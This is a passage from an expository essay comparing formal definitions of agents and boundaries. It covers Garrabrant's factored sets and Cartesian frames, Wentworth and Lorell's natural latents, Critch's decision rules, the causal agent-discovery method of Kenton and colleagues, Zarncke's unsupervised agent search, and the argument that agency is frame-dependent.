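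The factors also determine which "what if?" questions have answers. We can combine any two states into a third, which Garrabrant calls a chimera, by taking some factors from the first and the rest from the second. To ask what would happen if r₁ were on, we turn r₁ on and keep the other factors the same. But if r₁ and r₂ match, asking what would happen if they differed is ambiguous, since either switch could have flipped. Garrabrant calls a property *counterfactable* if its value fixes every factor in its history, so r₁ is counterfactable but whether r₁ and r₂ differ is not. If whether they differ were itself one of the factors, it would be counterfactable too. An agent that reasons from the wrong factors will therefore ask the wrong hypothetical questions about its own actions.

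### One factorization or several

By the time he wrote *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant no longer expected to find one true factorization behind every useful frame. Two factorizations can lack a common finer one, even with only four states. Suppose one person factors the states into X and Y, another factors them into X and Z, and both get their factors by grouping those of a finer factorization. Some of the finer factors would make up X, and the rest would have to make up both Y and Z. Y and Z would then be the same property, but they are different. Adding hidden factors doesn't help either, because X can't be orthogonal to both Y and Z in any model unless X never varies.

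Newcomb's problem has this structure. Let X be the choice, Y the prediction and Z whether the predictor is wrong. The matrix that favors taking both boxes uses X and Y, and the one that favors taking one box uses X and Z. No factored set has both pairs among its factors.

Statistics might favor one of them. Suppose 70% of people take one box, and the predictor is wrong about 1% of people in each group. Errors are then independent of the choice, but predictions aren't. If this pattern isn't a coincidence, the choice is strictly before the prediction, even though the predictor moves first. This order can differ from the order in time because an event's history contains what determines the event, not when it happens. If people's characters determine their choices and the predictor judges their characters, everything that determines the choice also helps determine the prediction, along with the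 predictor's mistakes. A two-boxer could accept all of this and still insist that nothing one does now will change what is in the boxes.

Factored sets also cannot represent what Garrabrant, in his note under *Boundaries vs Frames*, calls the "direction of entanglement". Two properties are entangled if their histories share a factor, which is a symmetric relation. The definition of time orders them only when one history contains the other. Consider a room's temperature and the mood of someone who has been adjusting the heater for an hour. The weather outside and the person's preferences have affected both, so the two histories may be identical. In that case each property counts as before the other, and the factored set does not record that the cold reached the person through the skin while the person acted through the hand. Critch's division of a boundary into passive and active parts depends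 on that distinction.

### Later work

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the usual language of random variables and presents it as an alternative to causal graphs. It shows that a graph generally can't represent all the independences among variables when some of them determine others. An example is a class's test scores, their average, and an inspector's slightly inaccurate report of the average. The scores add no information about the report once the average is known, and the average adds none once the scores are known, because the scores determine it. If d-separation in a graph implies both of these independences, it also implies that the report is independent of the scores and the average jointly. That is false, so no graph can correctly represent all the independences among these variables.

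A factored space avoids this difficulty because the average is another property with a history. Garrabrant and colleagues call the overlap test *structural independence* and prove that it generalizes the standard theorem about d-separation. They also show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space model. One motivation is the case where the data are pixels and the variables that matter, such as the positions of objects, are unknown functions of those pixels. But every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others, so the framework is more useful for describing candidate factors than for choosing among them.

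Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take a different approach and ask when two agents with different concepts will end up with matching ones. They imagine two agents that make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. X₁ and X₂ must be independent given each agent's latent, so each latent acts as a Markov blanket between them. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when the first agent can be sure that the second agent's latent determines its own.

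The first agent's latent must also be *redundant*, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A latent that meets both conditions is *natural*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the details of a distant one.

Let L be the natural latent and M the other agent's latent. L can be read off either X₁ or X₂, and the two readings always agree. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the readings can always agree only if M fixes their value. M therefore determines L. Conversely, the second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given either one. For the guarantee that M determines L to hold in both cases, each of X₁ and X₂ must determine L.

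Any two natural latents for the same observables therefore determine each other, so there is at most one, apart from relabeling. Requiring redundancy also removes a weakness of the blanket test, which even the complete state of the world passes. The complete state fails the redundancy requirement because nobody could work it out from one small part of the world.

Natural latents are unique in this sense but don't always exist. An exact one must be a variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine with certainty and that accounts for all the dependence between them. The earlier switches v, b and e don't meet this requirement. Although b was a Markov blanket, it matched v and e only nine times in ten, so knowing v leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about b. If v and e were instead separate banks of a hundred sensors, with each sensor independently matching b nine times in ten, the majority reading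 in either bank would almost always equal b. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results still hold with small errors of this kind.

They also assume that both agents agree on some way to split the observations into X₁ and X₂. This is a much weaker assumption than a full list of objects, but the theory still doesn't derive the split.

### The same question in physics

The search for factors has a close parallel in quantum mechanics, where a Hilbert space can be split into a system and an environment in many ways. Carroll and Singh's *Quantum Mereology* chooses among these splits by looking at how the whole changes over time. It favors a split in which the system behaves almost classically, meaning that certain states of the system become entangled with the environment only slowly and stay concentrated around a definite path instead of spreading out. Carroll and Singh propose an algorithm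 that could, in principle, find this split by minimizing a combination of entanglement growth and spreading. Unlike Garrabrant's method, which prefers independent factors, theirs allows the two parts to interact as long as one of them keeps a stable, roughly classical character. This criterion doesn't single out agents, since a planet in its orbit meets it at least as well as an animal does.

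## Which separations mark out an agent

Planets aren't the only awkward case. A Cartesian frame can have almost anything in the agent's place, including a coin.

Suppose a cricket captain calls heads or tails while a coin is in the air, and W records only whether he wins the toss. With the captain as the agent, the frame is:

| captain | coin lands heads | coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| call heads | win | lose |
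| call tails | lose | win |

With the coin as the agent, it is:

| coin | captain calls heads | captain calls tails |
|---|---|---|
| land heads | win | lose |
| land tails | lose | win |

The second frame is the dual of the first, and in this case swapping the two sides leaves the matrix unchanged, so anything the matrix implies about the captain also holds for the coin. Each has two options, controls nothing, and observes only the two trivial properties. If W recorded the call and the landing separately, the captain would control his call, but the coin would also control how it lands.

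A boulder beside the pitch has only one option, lying still, so its frame has a single row. Like the bystander with no say over the umbrella, it controls nothing and counts as observing everything. A modeler can also treat a boulder on a ridge as having two options, rolling north or rolling south. Its frame then has two rows, and it controls which valley it ends up in. The dual of that frame swaps agent and environment, so the weather becomes the agent.

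Requiring an agent to observe something doesn't exclude such cases. An engineer can wire a street lamp with a light sensor to be always on, always off, on only in the dark, or on only in the light. If these are the lamp's options, its matrix has the same structure as the umbrella frame with a forecast, and the lamp counts as observing whether it is dark.

### A language for agents and a test for them

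*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* starts from an agent's free choice among options, so none of this is a mistake in the theory.

The reader who brought up the gas in thermal equilibrium, in reply to *Boundaries vs Frames*, said that Garrabrant is looking for a language for studying agents in general, while Critch wants a necessary condition for a system to contain an agent. A system could meet that condition and still not contain an agent.

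Critch avoids the word "agent" in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* and writes instead about living systems, which he thinks are often not very agentic even when they have preferences. Besides dividing up the world, his definition requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going.

### A rule that the system keeps true

Critch defines a *decision rule* as any function that takes the present state of a system's viscera and boundary and gives probabilities for its next viscera and next action:

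r: V × A × P → Δ(V × A),

where Δ(V × A) is the set of probability distributions over pairs of a viscera state and an active boundary state. The environment is missing from the inputs. In the real world it may affect the system directly, so a decision rule can be wrong, and Critch scores each rule by its *description error*. One of his suggested measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how many extra bits of surprise someone suffers on average by predicting with the rule instead of the true probabilities.

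In the earlier example of a leak, a fair coin toss in the environment reaches the viscera directly, with an error rate of 11%. Someone who knows the toss can give the next state of the viscera a probability of 0.89 or 0.11. A decision rule can't use the toss, so the best it can do is 0.5 each way. Its description error is

0.89 log₂(0.89/0.5) + 0.11 log₂(0.11/0.5) ≈ 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50 bits,

which is also the infiltration. The two numbers always agree for the best possible rule under this measure, and any other rule has a larger error. Critch draws the weaker conclusion that a rule with no error at all requires zero infiltration.

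In the exact version, if a system has a tight boundary, some decision rule is bound to describe it well, so requiring a decision rule adds nothing to requiring a boundary unless the definition restricts which rules count. Critch assumes a family of rules with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. He says the choice of family isn't crucial for his post, but it does seem crucial for telling agents from other things.

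The rest of the condition is that the system's behavior must not make the rule less accurate at later steps. A paramecium, for example, constantly pumps out the water that seeps into it. If it stopped, it would burst, and no rule that ignored the pond could then predict what happened to its insides. By pumping, the paramecium preserves the boundary that makes its decision rule a good description.

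A boulder seems to pass as well. The rule "stay as you are" describes a boulder almost perfectly, and the boulder keeps that description accurate by staying as it is. Critch states explicitly that description error measures how well a rule predicts a system, not how well the system decides. One could exclude the boulder by admitting only rules that respond to the passive boundary in some interesting way, but that would require a definition of "interesting".

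Like a frame, the definition is also symmetric between the two sides. Critch pairs the decision rule with a *situation rule*, which predicts the environment and the passive boundary without using the viscera. An environment that keeps its situation rule accurate is hospitable, and he suggests this as a definition of a living system's niche. The organism's survival requires both rules to keep working. If we swap V with E and A with P, the two rules change places and the pond becomes a living system whose niche is the paramecium, so we still have to specify which side is the organism.

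To apply the condition, we need the probabilities of moving from one world state to another, a sequence of time steps, the functions that pick out the four components, and a family of rules. We can use these to compare the system's actual behavior with a description of it, but we can't determine from them whether the boulder would do anything else if staying still stopped working.

### Changing what an action does

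*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any plug a person could choose, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

This distinguishes the captain from the coin, although their matrices are identical. If we give the captain a coin that he knows will land heads, he calls heads, and likewise for tails, but the coin's odds stay the same however he calls.

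The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now move the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. The two numbers trade places, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed put and the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

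To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a *mechanism*, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, and the mechanism for its position is the slipperiness of the ice. An experimenter changes one variable or mechanism at a time, holds all but one of the others fixed, and records whether the remaining one responds.

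A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, so its position was only a means. But the mouse responds to changes in where the cheese is even though nothing further depends on getting it, and stops responding only when its choice no longer affects where it goes. The procedure therefore labels the choice a *decision* and getting the cheese a *utility*.

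Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five demanding assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally after every change the experimenter makes, which requires the agent to know about the change. A real mouse might keep turning right for days because it hadn't noticed that the cheese had moved, so a failure to adapt is weak evidence that something isn't an agent. The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. With twenty on-off variables, including the mechanisms, the simplest version measures each variable under every setting of the other nineteen, which takes 20 × 2¹⁹, or about ten million, experiments. More efficient versions exist, but they usually need further assumptions.

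A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. By this reasoning, a rock in a pipe is part of an agent if a plumber picked it to fit, but not if it rolled there by itself.

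The procedure's labels depend on the list of variables it starts from. The mouse's position becomes a utility if the list leaves out the cheese, and a decision if the list leaves out the mouse's choice. Among its advice on choosing variables, *Discovering Agents* requires that no value of one exclude a value of another. The variables must therefore combine freely, like the objects in a pre-factored world. A later version of the abstract, *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, acknowledges the dependence on the list by adding that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

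### Searching unlabeled recordings

An experimenter can't intervene on a recording. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* describes a program by Gunnar Zarncke that looks for agents in recorded data without labels such as "player 1's position". He tested it on a simulation in which several simple controllers share an environment. The program receives the values of all the simulation's variables over time and proceeds as follows:

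1. Discard variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, putting together variables that carry information about each other.
3. Check that each cluster has an approximate Markov blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state and the next state of everything outside may share at most ε bits of information.
4. If the check fails, reduce N and go back to step 2.
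5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal.

Zarncke gives no success rates but reports some failures. When agents share resources or otherwise interact, the program quickly merges them into one. This is a serious limitation, because interacting agents are the ones most people want to find. The merging follows from step 4, since a single cluster containing every variable has nothing outside it and can't fail the check. The program also tends to mislabel variables that seldom change, so Zarncke rewrote the simulated controllers to avoid rare changes.

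The program also treats agents that do exactly the same thing as a single agent. Several solar panels that respond to sunlight in the same way form one cluster, which passes the blanket test. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but came to accept it. The result resembles the earlier case of switch r₁ and its copy, which had to count as one agent before the possible worlds would factor. But "agent" here means little more than a cluster with a boundary, since the program applies no other test.

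Zarncke proposes further tests that the program doesn't yet include. An internal variable would count as memory if its past value helped to predict the agent's next internal state, even given the rest of the agent's present state. To find goals, he would look for the reward function that best explains the agent's behavior, treating some reward functions as more plausible than others from the start.

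Removing the labels hides which variables belong together, but the simulation's programmer still chose the variables. Zarncke also says that the method doesn't yet find agents in real-world data. According to his Foresight Institute profile page, *Gunnar Zarncke*, his 2026 project aims to find agents "without assuming them in advance", partly so that regulators can detect them regardless of what an AI system's designers say.

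Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, set a higher standard. An agent's actions must rest on beliefs and desires, make sense given its model of the world, and have causes traceable to its internal states. Few people would think a solar panel meets these criteria. But Wilson and colleagues express them in a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which hidden states produce observations and an agent chooses actions. This model can't describe anything until someone decides what counts as an observation and what counts as an action, so one must draw the boundary between agent and environment before applying the criteria.

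### Agency relative to a frame

Perhaps every test needs such a choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that one can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, which broadly means all the commitments an observer makes beforehand. They start from an account of agency with four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice.

**The system is an individual with a boundary.** Niels Bohr described a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. Jiang's learning program also has more than one possible boundary. The boundary could contain a whole neural network and a random number generator, or only the network's last few layers, and the best policy can change with the boundary.

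**The system is the source of its own action.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball gets its energy from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely on a test by Kenton and colleagues, which can find an agent under one plausible choice of variables and no agent under another.

**It has a goal.** A system's behavior can't rule out that it has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If every outcome has a reward of zero, for example, any behavior is optimal. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

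**It adapts.** Observers may disagree about whether a fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive, because its output changes with its input but the same input always gives the same output.

Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is also relative to the frame. They call the argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of a reference frame to later work.

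Abel and colleagues argue convincingly that a claim about agency is incomplete until someone specifies the frame. Their description of the choice of frame as arbitrary is less convincing. A mountain's height is also relative to a reference point, but surveyors have agreed to use sea level, and which of two mountains is higher doesn't depend on that agreement. Abel and colleagues ask how one should choose a frame, and mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. If one frame predicted a system's behavior much better than the others, agency would still be relative to a frame, but observers would have a reason to use the same one.

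### What each side could show

Critch expects boundaries to have a "(relatively) objective" meaning because he defines them with mutual information and causation, which people can share even when their values differ. He also speculates that living systems tend to develop common standards for respecting one another's boundaries, and suspects that there is a theorem to prove. A LessWrong post, *looking for papers on general formalizations of agency*, expresses the more ambitious hope of detecting whatever is agent-like in an arbitrary dynamical system.

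Agreement between observers who started from different variables would support this hope. Suppose one team records a pond as chemical concentrations on a grid, and another records it as large-scale patterns that overlap across the whole pond. If both teams drew the boundary around the same paramecium, it would be hard to attribute that boundary to either team's choice of variables. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that natural latents determine one another is a result of this kind, but it concerns concepts in general and requires the observers to agree on how to split their observations.

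The best evidence for frame-dependence would be two descriptions of the same system that are equally simple and predict it equally well, where one contains an agent and the other doesn't. A rock described as wanting to be a rock doesn't qualify, because the goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts. A proof that every reasonable frame identifies the same agents would be strong evidence against frame-dependence, provided that the definition of "reasonable" didn't already depend on which things are agents.

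Kenton and colleagues give an example close to the one the frame-dependence side needs. In a common design for learning programs, an *actor* chooses actions and a *critic* estimates the reward each action will bring. When the model includes all the variables, their procedure finds two agents. The actor chooses actions to get a high estimate from the critic, and the critic adjusts its estimates to make them accurate. With fewer variables, the same program appears as one agent that chooses actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, so the number of agents depends on the variables, although each description contains at least one.

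Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether we include its designers. Someone who believes in objective boundaries can accept both results, because a thermostat and a thermostat with its designers are different systems. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply. They grant that choosing a boundary may differ from the other three choices, since it determines which system we are talking about, but answer that their case doesn't rest on the boundary alone. If so, the most important examples are those where both sides agree on which system they mean but still disagree about whether it has a goal.
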